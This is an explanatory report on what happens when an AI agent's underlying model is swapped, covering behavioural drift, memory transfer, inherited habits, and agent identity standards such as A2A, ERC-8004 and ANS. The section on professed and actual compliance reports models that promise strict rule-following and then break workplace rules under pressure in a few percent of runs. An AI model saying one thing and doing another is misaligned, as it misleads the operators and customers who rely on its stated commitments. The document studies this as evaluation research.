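Some recent updates break much less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers six model families on judging whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong 2.3% of the judgements that Gemini 3.7 Flash had got right. Both are closed models. At that rate, about nine of the invoicing agent's 388 good tasks would go wrong.

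That figure came from a fairly simple prompt. A more complex one, which made the model grade against a rubric, produced much higher losses for nearly every model family. Two operators making the same swap could therefore see quite different losses, depending on how they wrote their prompts. Going back to the old model can also lose more than the original update did. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but reversing it lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

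If an operator could tell in advance which tasks would flip, it could send those to a person or keep the old model for them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tests signals that might predict flips across six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best signal on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to an answer worked better. No signal worked everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best one. The bookkeeping firm would probably have to run its own tasks to find out which ones flip.

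### One persona on three models

Kang and colleagues tested whether an agent's persona and memories keep its behaviour steady when the model changes. They used three open models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They gave each model the same persona, an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the same three memories of past weeks in which the assistant had resisted pressure to cut corners.

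The 96 test items came from PACT, a benchmark of rule-following at work. They covered one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains, with eight versions of each scenario. The versions differed in the kind of pressure (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule did not apply) and in whether the instructions contained an explicit order to comply.

In each run, the agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then read the scenario, chose among several options, and answered a message challenging its choice. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

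Kang and colleagues ran each model under four conditions:

- with the persona and memories
- with the same files again, in a fresh session
- without the persona and memories, but with the task's own rules
- with an extra note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed and its identity and values had not

Five runs of each item, for three models and four conditions, made 5,760 runs.

The fresh session measures replication variance, the ordinary variation between runs that a change must exceed to count as drift.

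| Model | Followed the rules under pressure | Difference in a fresh session | Effect of persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |

Swapping between GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, between Gemma and DeepSeek by 2.5, and between GLM and DeepSeek by 0.7. Kang and colleagues count the two larger changes as drift because both exceed the replication variance and have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero.

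Those two results are fairly weak. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one looks significant by luck, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for this. The interval for Gemma and DeepSeek runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points, so almost any correction would widen it to include zero. The interval for GLM and Gemma, 0.7 to 6.2 points, would be borderline even if corrected only for the three pairwise comparisons. All the runs also use just 12 scenarios. Kang and colleagues left out 13 to 20 of GLM's 480 runs in each condition because the judge could not classify them. That is roughly 3 to 4% of the runs, about as large as the differences in question.

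The lack of a detectable difference between GLM and DeepSeek doesn't show that behaviour survives a swap between them. The interval for that pair runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, so the change could be larger than the 3.3 points that counted as drift elsewhere. To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher decides beforehand how large a change would be tolerable and then checks that the whole interval lies within that limit. An operator that could accept a change of four points might be satisfied with this pair, but one that could accept only two would need more data. Similar totals could also hide flips, since the two models may have broken the rules in different scenarios.

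The best-supported finding is that the persona and memory files helped Gemma follow the rules. The interval, 3.3 to 8.7 points, is far enough from zero that it would still exclude zero after a reasonable correction. Gemma followed the rules least often of the three models without the files and most often with them. An operator that moved its agent from Gemma to GLM would keep the same files but could no longer count on them to make any difference. The extra note about an unchanged identity had no significant effect on any model.

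Kang and colleagues wrote the persona and memories themselves and gave every model the same text. In a real swap, the agent's notes have accumulated under the old model and may suit it better than its successor. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that such notes could make a swap in one direction more harmful than the reverse, an effect their design could not detect.

### Professed and actual compliance

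Before the pressure began, every model's answers in every run expressed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules, with or without the persona. The average ratings were between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. Under pressure, with the persona in place, Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%.

Kang and colleagues use "say-do gap" for the difference between what a model promises and what it does. Every model made the same promise, so the gap equals each model's failure rate, and the promise doesn't help predict which model will fail. An operator that checked its agent after a swap by asking about its principles would conclude that nothing had changed. A more specific question, such as which rule applies to a given case, might separate the models better, but Kang and colleagues did not try one.

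Even the choices in this experiment were only statements, because the agents picked options from a list without sending an invoice or changing a record. Kang and colleagues cite a study of six leading models by Cartagena and Teixeira, which found that a model's safe behaviour in text does not carry over to its actions through tools. An agent that picks the compliant option from a list might still send the wrong invoice.

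### What the new model can recall

The firm's notes about its customers are a large part of what it keeps after a swap. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well one model can use memory that another model wrote. They generated 48 artificial work histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so a model could know them only from the history. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

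The study compared four ways of storing an agent's history. The agent can keep the full text and reread it every time, or cut the text into passages and search them for each question. Alternatively, the model can write condensed notes and rely on those, or fill in a fixed schema of records with fields such as project, deadline and date.

Goyal and Ray measured transfer by giving each model the other's memory and comparing its score with what it achieved using its own. Swapping fixed-schema records changed scores by about a tenth of a point or less. Swapping notes lowered Qwen's score by 13.3 points and raised Llama's by 9.9. These two effects largely cancel, so a test that Goyal and Ray had planned in advance showed no average loss from inheriting notes. But an operator switches models in only one direction, so the average is of little use to them.

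In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the facts needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept only 64.5%, even though they were longer.

A customer would make a different comparison, between the agent before the swap and the same agent afterwards. The scores that Goyal and Ray report make this possible:

| How the agent stores its history | Correct answers when Qwen replaces Llama | Correct answers when Llama replaces Qwen |
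|---|---|---|
| Full text | 71.2% → 91.1% | 91.1% → 71.2% |
| Searchable passages | 53.5% → 56.5% | 56.5% → 53.5% |
| Notes by the old model | 37.6% → 33.9% | 47.2% → 47.5% |
| Fixed schema | 84.6% → 98.8% | 98.8% → 84.5% |

Qwen was the better model with every format when it used its own memory. But an agent that relied on notes got slightly worse when Qwen replaced Llama, because Qwen had to work from the notes Llama had written. With the fixed schema, the stored facts survived the swap almost perfectly, but the agent's recall still rose by 14 points because Qwen was better at using the records. Portable memory lets the new model perform at its own level, which may be well above or below the level that customers rated.

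Goyal and Ray also examined where the agents lost information. For notes, they attributed about 80% of errors to the writing stage, when the model left facts out or garbled them. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help, because the facts were no longer there. For searchable passages, about 81% of errors occurred because the search missed the right passage.

Passage search depends on an embedding model, a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages by similarity. Operators replace these models too. Converting the whole index to a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0 points. The half-converted index produced no error message because both versions use lists of the same length.

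Repairing bad notes was hard. Using the notes alone, neither model could restore 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes in any of the 48 histories. When also given the original text, Qwen reached that level for 34 histories, at a typical cost of 76 cents each, but Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit every time. Rebuilding a passage index always worked and cost about a cent.

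Based on these results, they advise an operator to test the new model on the old memory before the swap, in the direction it intends to move. The operator should also build a complete new index alongside the old one before switching to it, and record which model and settings produced each memory. If privacy rules allow, it should keep a protected copy of the original history, because details left out of the agent's notes can't be recovered from them. The bookkeeping firm, for example, would keep the delivery notes and customer emails as well as the agent's summaries of them.

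Goyal and Ray also tried a quick check with 20 questions. It was accurate enough to reject an obviously bad swap, but its score typically differed from the full score by about ten points, so they advise against using it to approve a swap.

The study's models are small and old by current standards, and its schema was designed around the same artificial events that the questions covered. A long argument with a customer about a damaged delivery would not fit so neatly into predefined fields.

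*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among seven newer models, most of them closed, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote notes on multi-step questions, then tried to answer the questions from its own notes and from every other model's. Models scored 13.7 points higher on one set of questions and 25.9 points higher on another when they read their own notes rather than another model's, on a 0 to 100 scale that measures overlap with the correct answer.

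Yang and colleagues then trained two small models to rewrite the notes, one when an agent stores them and the other just before another model reads them. This almost eliminated the advantage of reading one's own notes and roughly doubled the average scores, from 29.7 to 57.3 and from 38.8 to 75.1. Rewriting failed in the experiment by Goyal and Ray, probably because the notes there had already lost the facts, whereas Yang and colleagues trained their rewriters on examples that had led to correct answers. The comparison used only 34 questions from each set, and the notes had to last for only one question, so it does not show whether the method would work on notes that an agent had collected over 400 jobs.

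### Habits that pass through old records

An agent's records also contain examples of how it did its work, and a new model may imitate them. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this with agents that use tools to shop online, plan trips and search the web. Each job took several sessions, and later sessions depended on earlier ones. The shopping agent, for example, had to buy six compatible products on one budget. Choi and colleagues changed the model partway through and let the new one read the complete record of what the old one had thought and done.

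The clearest example is the length of the agents' product searches. Working alone, a small Qwen model used 3.8 words per search and a larger one used 8.2. The larger model's searches shrank to about 4.5 words when it took over from the smaller one, and the smaller model's grew to about 7.9 when it took over from the larger one. After taking over, the larger model also mentioned checking its work less often, at almost exactly the smaller model's rate.

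These habits coincided with changes in results. Strong models usually did worse with a weak model's records than with their own, and weak models did better after inheriting a strong model's. Part of this is unsurprising, since an agent that inherits five good purchases is better placed to make a sixth. But a weaker form of the pattern persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only cases in which the old and new models had succeeded and failed in the same earlier sessions.

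Replacing the records with summaries reduced the imitation, which helped the larger Qwen model when it took over from the smaller one but hurt the smaller model in the reverse swap. The larger model completed 29.9% of the remaining tasks with summaries and 23.7% with full records, while the smaller model completed 14.7% with summaries and 28.6% with full records. Choi and colleagues also tested agents that switched back and forth between two models. In every setting, these agents did better when they kept the stronger model's records intact and summarised the weaker one's than when they kept all records in full. To do this, an operator has to know which model produced each record.

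A detailed record of past work seems to influence a model more than a description of its principles does. Both experiments included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The persona and memories that Kang and colleagues wrote had no significant effect on its compliance, but when it was given the small Qwen model's shopping records, the length of its searches moved 73% of the way to the small model's. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the results give some support to the view that an agent's identity lies in its memory, at least if the memory preserves how the agent worked as well as what it concluded.

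But the imitation may not last. In the web-search job, the records often grew too long, so the system replaced them with a summary. Most of the habits then moved back towards the new model's own. An operator that tests its agent the day after a swap could therefore see familiar behaviour that drifts weeks later, as the old records drop out of the model's context.

Choi and colleagues ran each condition once. They could not include closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies do not reveal the models' full reasoning.

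### Closed models that take over halfway

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) did test closed models. Agents tried to fix real software bugs, and automated tests checked whether each repair worked. Partway through a repair, the researchers switched the agent between a cheap model and a more capable one from the same company. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

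The table shows how much of the capable model's quality advantage over the cheap one the agent kept after the switch. A score of 0% means the agent did only as well as the cheap model working alone, and 100% means it matched the capable model.

| Switch | New model sees the full record of the work | New model sees only the edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 47% | 64% |
| Luna to Sol | 36% | 84% |
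| Opus to Haiku | 50% | 28% |
| Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% |

Switching from a cheap model to a capable one mid-task gave less than half the expected improvement when the capable model read everything the cheap one had done. It did better when it saw only the files. A cheap model, however, benefited from reading the capable model's record. For the Claude pair, Ganz and colleagues found that discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus was cheaper than continuing ($0.90 per task instead of $1.61) and more successful. The bookkeeping firm would probably do better to finish or restart its open invoices when it upgrades than to let the new model pick them up halfway.

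The effect can appear in a single reply. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model conduct a conversation and another write only the last reply. They used nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared each model's last reply with the one it gave after conducting the whole conversation itself. Of the 72 possible switches, 16 made a statistically significant difference on a test of answering questions about a text, and 18 did on an instruction-following test. Chance alone would produce about four. On the instruction-following test, the changes ranged from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 13.

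Staying with one provider only partly protects against changes in behaviour. Switching among the three GPT-5 models had almost no effect on question answering, but the smallest model scored about ten points higher on following instructions after either of the others had conducted the conversation. This improvement is still a change in behaviour, and the agent would lose it in the next conversation that the small model conducted alone.

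### Which qualities transfer

An agent's skill depends mostly on its current model. After the swap, the firm's agent will probably read delivery notes and add up totals about as well as the new model can, and its 388 good ratings are weak evidence of how well that will be. Inherited records can pull performance towards the old model's level, for better or worse, but the effect is hard to predict without a trial. A higher average score also doesn't show which customers will get wrong invoices for the first time.

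The evidence on compliance is more limited. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, all three models followed the rules in more than 90% of cases, with only small differences between them. This is mildly encouraging for an operator choosing among those models, but the finding does not extend to closed models or to rules that an agent could break by acting, such as a rule against billing for goods before they arrive.

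Working style transfers well if the new model can read full records of the old one's work, but bad habits transfer too. Both may fade as the records disappear. Recall depends on how the information was stored. Structured facts and original documents survive a swap, but the quality of a model's own notes is limited by the ability of the model that wrote them.

None of these experiments followed a working agent and its customers through a swap, so there is no direct evidence on whether an agent's earlier ratings predict its later ones. They also did not test memory built up over months of real work, or how a new model handles a dispute that its predecessor had partly settled. The changes also vary too much in size to justify reducing the weight of old ratings by a standard amount. Between successive releases, Mistral's truthfulness score moved by about one point and Qwen's by as much as 27.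 A customer who sees only the agent's name cannot tell which kind of swap has taken place.

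## What agent cards and registries record about the model

Customers could judge a model swap better if the agent's public listing named its model. Developers have designed several formats for such listings, mainly so that agents run by different companies can find one another and send one another work. A customer's purchasing agent might read the invoicing agent's listing, check a signature and send it a job without a person reviewing the listing or the signature. Most of these formats do not require the operator to name the model, so the bookkeeping firm could replace its model and leave the listing unchanged.

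### The A2A agent card

An agent card is a published file that lists an agent's name, skills, address and version. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give each other work. According to an explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation, Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

*A2A agent cards*, on specification.website, lists the required fields as the agent's name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills. An operator may add its own name, a link to documentation, security requirements, an icon and signatures. Neither list includes a field for the model.

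The version field comes closest to recording the model, but Google Cloud's *AgentCard* defines it only as the version of the agent. The operator decides what counts as a new version. After swapping models, the bookkeeping firm could change the number from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, change it to 1.0.1 as it would for a minor fix, or leave it alone.

A2A added card signatures in version 0.3 and specified how to produce and check them in version 1.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The operator's software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and then signs the result. The customer's software puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature against it. If someone has changed the card's contents since it was signed, the check fails.

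The signature check protects customers from a forged card, but it doesn't help them notice a model swap. If the firm leaves the version at 1.0.0, the card doesn't change and the old signature still passes. If the firm changes the number, it has to sign the card again, and a customer who fetches it sees 2.0.0 with no reason given. The new card also replaces the old one at the same address, so only a customer who kept a copy can notice the difference.

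Leaving the model out makes engineering sense. A2A does not describe what an agent calls inside its own process, so operators can rearrange their systems without breaking their customers' software. Storyteq, which publishes A2A cards for its agents, treats the card as a contract and warns developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection. This works well for sending and receiving jobs, but less well once customers attach ratings to the card, because the ratings depend on the parts that the card leaves out.

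A2A lets developers extend the card. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) uses an extension to list the registries in which an agent appears. An operator could add the agent's model in the same way, but a customer's software would have no reason to look for a field that the protocol doesn't define.

### Ratings filed under an agent number

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing and rating agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no single party can rewrite). De Rossi and colleagues proposed it so that agents from different organisations could choose one another without any earlier relationship. Their first version, from August 2025, identified an agent by a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and relied on the A2A card for everything else.

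Ethereum's text from autumn 2025 defined three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description, picture and endpoints (the addresses where other software can reach the agent). The owner can replace this file at any time.

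The registration file has no model field. The "version" beside each endpoint is the version of the communication protocol, such as 0.3.0 for A2A, so the firm would have nothing to update after its swap. Even if the firm had named its model in the description and then edited that sentence, the edit might leave no trace. Owners can keep the file on an ordinary web server and change it without recording anything on the blockchain. If they use a storage system whose addresses depend on the content, any edit produces a new address, which they have to record publicly.

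The reputation registry stores each customer rating under the agent's number, the customer's blockchain address and a running count of that customer's ratings. In the autumn text, each rating was a score from 0 to 100 with two optional tags and an optional link to a longer file. Suppose the invoicing agent's customers had given 100 for each good task and 0 for each bad one. Anyone who requested a summary from the registry would get a count of 400 and an average of 97, and would get the same figures the day after the swap.

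Readers can filter the summary by customer or tag, but not by date or the agent's version. A scoring service that knew when the model changed could still separate old ratings from new ones, because the blockchain preserves their order. Customers could also tag their ratings with the model's name, but they would have to learn it from the firm.

The autumn text had a better place for this information. Before a customer could leave a rating, the agent's owner or operator had to sign an authorisation containing the agent's number, the customer's address and an expiry date. The operator knows which model it has configured when it accepts a job, so the authorisation could have included the model too. A newer version of the interface has dropped this step. According to RNWY, a site that explains the standard, anyone except the agent's owner can now submit feedback.

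Ethereum's main network has had working ERC-8004 registries since January 2026. According to a guide by Ethernal, the feedback function in the newer interface takes the agent's number, a value and tags. The value can now represent a percentage, a response time or a sum of money as well as a score. According to RNWY, the file linked to the feedback can contain "model/version information", but customers can leave ratings without it. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one of the first ratings, which gave agent 14645 a score of 80 and praised somebody for having "standardized agent interactions". The rating did not identify a model or a task. It included the entry "version: 1.0" but did not specify whether this was the version of the agent or of the feedback form.

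RNWY notes that under the newer interface, the registry clears an agent's payment address when the owner transfers its token, and the new owner must prove control of a wallet before setting another. The ratings stay with the agent's number, so selling a token resembles selling a firm's name, which Tadelis studied, except that the sale is visible on the blockchain. A model swap changes neither the token nor the payment address, so it is less visible than a sale, even though it may affect the next invoice more.

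Operators who want to disclose their model can already do so. The identity registry lets an owner attach any kind of extra entry to an agent's number, and each change to an entry produces a public event. If the bookkeeping firm created an entry called "model" and kept it up to date, customers would have a dated history of its model changes. The standard does not require this, and a firm switching to a cheaper model has a reason not to disclose the change.

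### A developer's objection

Soon after the first text appeared, an AI developer pointed out in the *ERC-8004* thread on a forum for Ethereum developers that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 made the language model part of an agent's signature, although agents can behave very differently with different models. The developer called this a big gap and asked whether there was any way to ensure consistent behaviour.

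A participant defending the design replied that this was why the standard let people choose among types of validation. The participant said that if a service depends on a particular model, its operator should have others re-run the work or have the hardware attest to what it ran, and that otherwise "it is fine to simply rely on reputation."

The first half of this answer is reasonable. Checking every job would be a waste for an agent that orders pizza, and the validation registry gives operators somewhere to record checks when more money is at stake. But the registry files the results under the agent's number, like the ratings, so a check from last month is evidence about the model the agent used then. The second half depends on the claim the developer was questioning, that ratings earned with one model help predict how the next will perform.

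Another developer in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that an agent's outputs will never match its earlier outputs, so people will come to see the ratings as flawed. That overstates the problem, because a rating for an agent that handles invoices is still informative if the agent gets about the same share of them right, even though no two invoices are identical.

Adding a model field would not make the registries' current ratings reliable. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Most reviewers behaved like groups of fake accounts under common control.

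| Blockchain | Reviewers showing signs of coordination | Rated agents with no valid feedback once Xiong and colleagues removed suspect ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation registry cannot serve as a signal of trust in its current form. Reviewers use different scales, few ratings are tied to a verifiable transaction, and manipulating a score costs very little. A marketplace that lets only paying customers leave ratings would avoid many of these problems. Its ratings would be worth carrying over, but it would still have to decide whether an agent should keep them when its underlying model changes.

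### A new name for every version

The Agent Name Service (ANS) makes the version part of the agent's name. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues describe the scheme in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. The scheme ties every agent to a domain name, and Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names.

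Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent that must send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. One danger is an impostor with a similar domain name. The other is a genuine supplier that passes a security audit and then "quietly" updates its model. The supplier's certificate (a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a name) stays valid, even though the system is no longer the one the auditors examined.

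The ANS draft requires a new version number and a new registration for every change to an agent's software or capabilities. An ANS name combines the version with the domain, so a firm's agent might go from v1.0.0.invoices.example to v1.1.0.invoices.example. The draft lists a change of "code/config" as the trigger. Replacing the model means changing at least a line of configuration, so a planned swap appears to require a new version and registration.

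The firm would register the swap as follows:

1. It sends a registration authority the agent's domain, new version number and endpoints, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the firm controls the domain by asking it to publish a particular value there.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate for the versioned name. The firm's server certificate, which covers only the domain, can stay the same.
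4. The authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to a transparency log, a public list to which its operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove them unnoticed.
5. The firm publishes the new version's details in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

The server certificate lets ordinary software connect to the same address after every update, while the identity certificate ties a key to one version. Customer software that checks only the server certificate gets the same result before and after the swap, so it has to look at the directory entry or the log to find the version.

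The log uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data produces a completely different hash. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. The log's operator signs the root. To prove that the firm's registration is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the customer's software recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. This proof needs about log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries, so a proof for a billion entries needs about 30 hashes and fits in less than a kilobyte. Backdating or deleting a registration would change the root, and anyone holding the old root could notice.

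Each registration should also have a "supersedes" link to the one before it, so a customer could trace all the earlier versions. Courtney and colleagues write that every event in the log has this link, but their sample event does not include it. They let separate scoring services decide how ratings should carry over between versions.

The sample registration, log event and public trust card have no field for the model. The trust card can refer to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which could name the model. That list is optional, and in the sample the operator issues its own. A customer who checked all these records would know when version 1.0.0 became 1.1.0, but might not know whether the firm had changed the model or corrected a spelling mistake in a prompt.

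### Whether a silent update would trigger anything

ANS depends on the operator to report each change. If the firm swapped its model and registered nothing, its certificates would stay valid and its listing would still show version 1.0.0. The draft provides for monitoring services, but they check only the agent's directory entries, its trust card, and the files that define its interfaces against the official record, and a model swap need not change any of these.

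An update by the model provider is even harder to catch. If the firm uses OpenAI's chat-latest, its code and configuration don't change when OpenAI puts a new model behind that name, so even a conscientious operator might read the rule and conclude that it had nothing to register. The fix OpenAI made to GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September would also have gone unrecorded. The same would be true if the provider's router began sending more work to a smaller model.

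The draft does make it riskier for an operator to hide a model swap for long. Registrations expire (after seven months in the sample), and an operator may renew one only if the code has not changed. A firm that replaced its model and then renewed version 1.0.0 would have misrepresented its agent in a public log.

Courtney and colleagues say the scheme can prove "which version was declared and when", but they leave proof of what is running to future work.

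The draft was due to expire on October 15, 2026. The Linux Foundation launched its successor as a project on November 10, with a specification in seven documents and the support of 11 organisations. When the foundation announced its plans in June, CIO Dive reported that the service would let users verify whether an agent's code and operational history "remain unchanged", a much stronger guarantee than the April draft could provide.

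Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the new specification's documents as drafts under active development, and its sample name still includes a version number. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that operators can never reuse a version number and that the identity certificate has become optional. If that is right, an agent may have a versioned name without an identity certificate, and customers would have to rely on the log. Le Fil IA also reports that before one agent trusts another, it checks that the log contains the other agent's certificate, that the other agent's registration is current, and that the other agent holds the matching private key. An invoicing agent with a new, undeclared model would pass all these checks.

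### Formats that name the model

AgentFacts, a format for agent metadata associated with a directory called the NANDA index, records the model. It has one field for the agent's baseline model, which is the trained model on which the operator built the agent, and another for the version. If the operator changed the agent's instructions, only the version should change, but a model swap should change both fields. A customer could then tell a swap from a smaller edit, which the version number alone does not allow.

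The field helps only if operators fill it in precisely. An entry such as "GPT-5" would cover several releases, and "chat-latest" would remain correct no matter how often the underlying model changed.

Governments have not yet settled what an agent's identity should include. Courtney and colleagues say that regulators are moving towards mandatory verifiable identity, citing an early 2026 request for public comments on AI agent security from a centre at NIST, the US standards agency. A request for comments imposes no obligations, and an agency could require proof of who runs an agent without requiring the operator to name the agent's model.

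| Scheme | Names the model | Keeps a version history | What supports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card | No | No, each card replaces the last | The operator's word, with an optional signature |
| ERC-8004 | Only if the operator or a customer adds it | Only for entries on the blockchain | The operator's word, with optional checks of single jobs |
| ANS v2 draft | No | Yes, in a public log | The operator's word, with proof of the date and of who controls the domain |
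| AgentFacts | Yes | It has a version field | The word of whoever fills in the field |

### What a declared version proves

None of the four schemes proves to customers which model is running, and adding signatures would not change this. Suppose the firm publishes a signed card naming an expensive model, registers the card in the log, but sends its customers' jobs to a cheap model. A customer who ran every available check would find nothing wrong, because the signature proves only that the firm made the statement and that nobody has altered it, and the log proves only that the firm made it by a certain date.

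An honest operator can also publish a false record, even a signed one, because it has to trust the provider to run the model it asked for.

Ethereum's autumn text also acknowledges that the registry can prove that a registration file belongs to an agent, but not that the agent has the advertised capabilities. Stronger evidence has to come from the computer that runs the model or from tests of the agent's behavior.

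A declaration is still useful. Many operators do not want to deceive anyone but currently have no standard place to report a model change. A dated declaration lets a marketplace separate the ratings from before and after the change. It also makes deception riskier, because a firm that names the wrong model has signed a specific lie. Without a declaration, the firm could leave a vague version number unchanged and say that it never promised anything about the model.

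### A minimal record

A useful record could be quite short. It would name the exact release of the model, with its date, and include one hash of the agent's instructions and another of its tool definitions. It would also have a start date, a link to the previous record and the operator's signature. The invoicing agent's two records might look like this:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
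| Model release | Model A, dated March 3, 2026 | Model B, dated September 9, 2026 |
| Hash of instructions | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Hash of tool definitions | b480… | e92f… |
| In force from | April 10, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| Previous record | None | Hash of record 1 |

A customer could see from these records that the firm had changed the model and the tools on December 1 and kept the instructions. The hashes keep the instructions private, which matters to a firm that treats its prompts as a trade secret. The firm can also prove later which instructions it was using by producing the original text. But a hash shows only that something changed, not how much, so correcting a comma would look the same as rewriting the whole prompt.

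The link uses the same principle as the transparency log. Because record 2 includes a hash of record 1, the firm cannot alter record 1 without breaking the link. It could still replace both records with a new pair, so somebody else, such as the marketplace, needs to keep a dated copy.

Ratings would then need to refer to a record. The simplest way is for the agent to send a receipt containing the current record's hash with each finished job, and for the customer's rating to include that hash. Customers would not have to know anything about models. The marketplace could report that the agent had 388 good ratings out of 400 under record 1 and none yet under record 2. It would still have to decide how much the old ratings count, but it could base that decision on what had changed.

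This record leaves out the agent's memory, although memory is part of the configuration. The invoicing agent may add to its customer notes after every job, so including a hash of them would have produced about 400 records with one rating each. Starting a new record only when the operator wipes the memory, replaces it or converts it to another format would be more sensible. Similarly, for the software around the model, a new record makes sense when the firm replaces the program that runs the agent's tools, but not when it changes the colour of a button.

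Some operators will not want to name their model, because competitors could copy the choice. They could instead publish a hash of the name combined with a long random number. If they hashed the name alone, a competitor could identify the model by hashing every name on the providers' price lists. Customers would see that the model had changed without learning what it was, and the operator could reveal the name and the number to an auditor.

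The model's release date may be the hardest field to fill in. A firm using GPT-6 Astra, for example, can give only an undated name. Such an operator should mark the entry as undated, which at least warns customers that the model could change without a new record. Only the provider can solve this problem, by giving each build its own identifier and returning it with every answer. If a router chooses among several models, the record should list them all, and the receipt for each job should name the one that did the work.

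Operators could publish such a record without a new registry. They could put it in an extension to the A2A card or in the additional entries that ERC-8004 allows. The April draft of ANS would let them refer to it in the trust card, among the claims about audits and software components.

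## Detecting a model change that was not declared

A record of which model an agent uses is only as reliable as the operator's honesty and knowledge, so researchers have developed tests that look for changes in the model's answers. These tests work fairly well for someone who can call the model directly, but they are much less useful to a customer who sees only the agent's finished work, such as an invoice.

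### How a model changes without notice

Some model names, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, are designed to refer to different models over time. Anthropic's current names are fixed. Its *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that a model ID refers to one version for as long as the ID exists. The guarantee does not cover the aliases, or short names, that Anthropic accepts for some earlier models. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically switched an alias to the newest version within a week of that version's release. Aliases and full IDs can look alike. For example, claude-opus-4-6 is a full ID, while claude-opus-4-5 is short for an ID that ends in a date.

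Providers also force changes by retiring old models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises longer notice for most models but warns that it may retire preview versions with as little as two weeks' notice. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the operator will notice the change, but its customers may not.

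Customers can easily check an agent's listing against the retirement date of the model it names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms on November 30, 2026. If the invoicing agent's listing still names that model in December and the agent still sends invoices, the listing is probably out of date. It may still be accurate if the firm uses the model through a partner such as Amazon Bedrock, because partners set their own retirement dates.

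A company that resells access to a model may also send requests to a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They checked 24 endpoints (here, one model sold by one company) from three popular resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed the check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. These results reveal little about operators that buy directly from the provider, but a firm that uses a reseller to save money could easily get the wrong model without knowing it.

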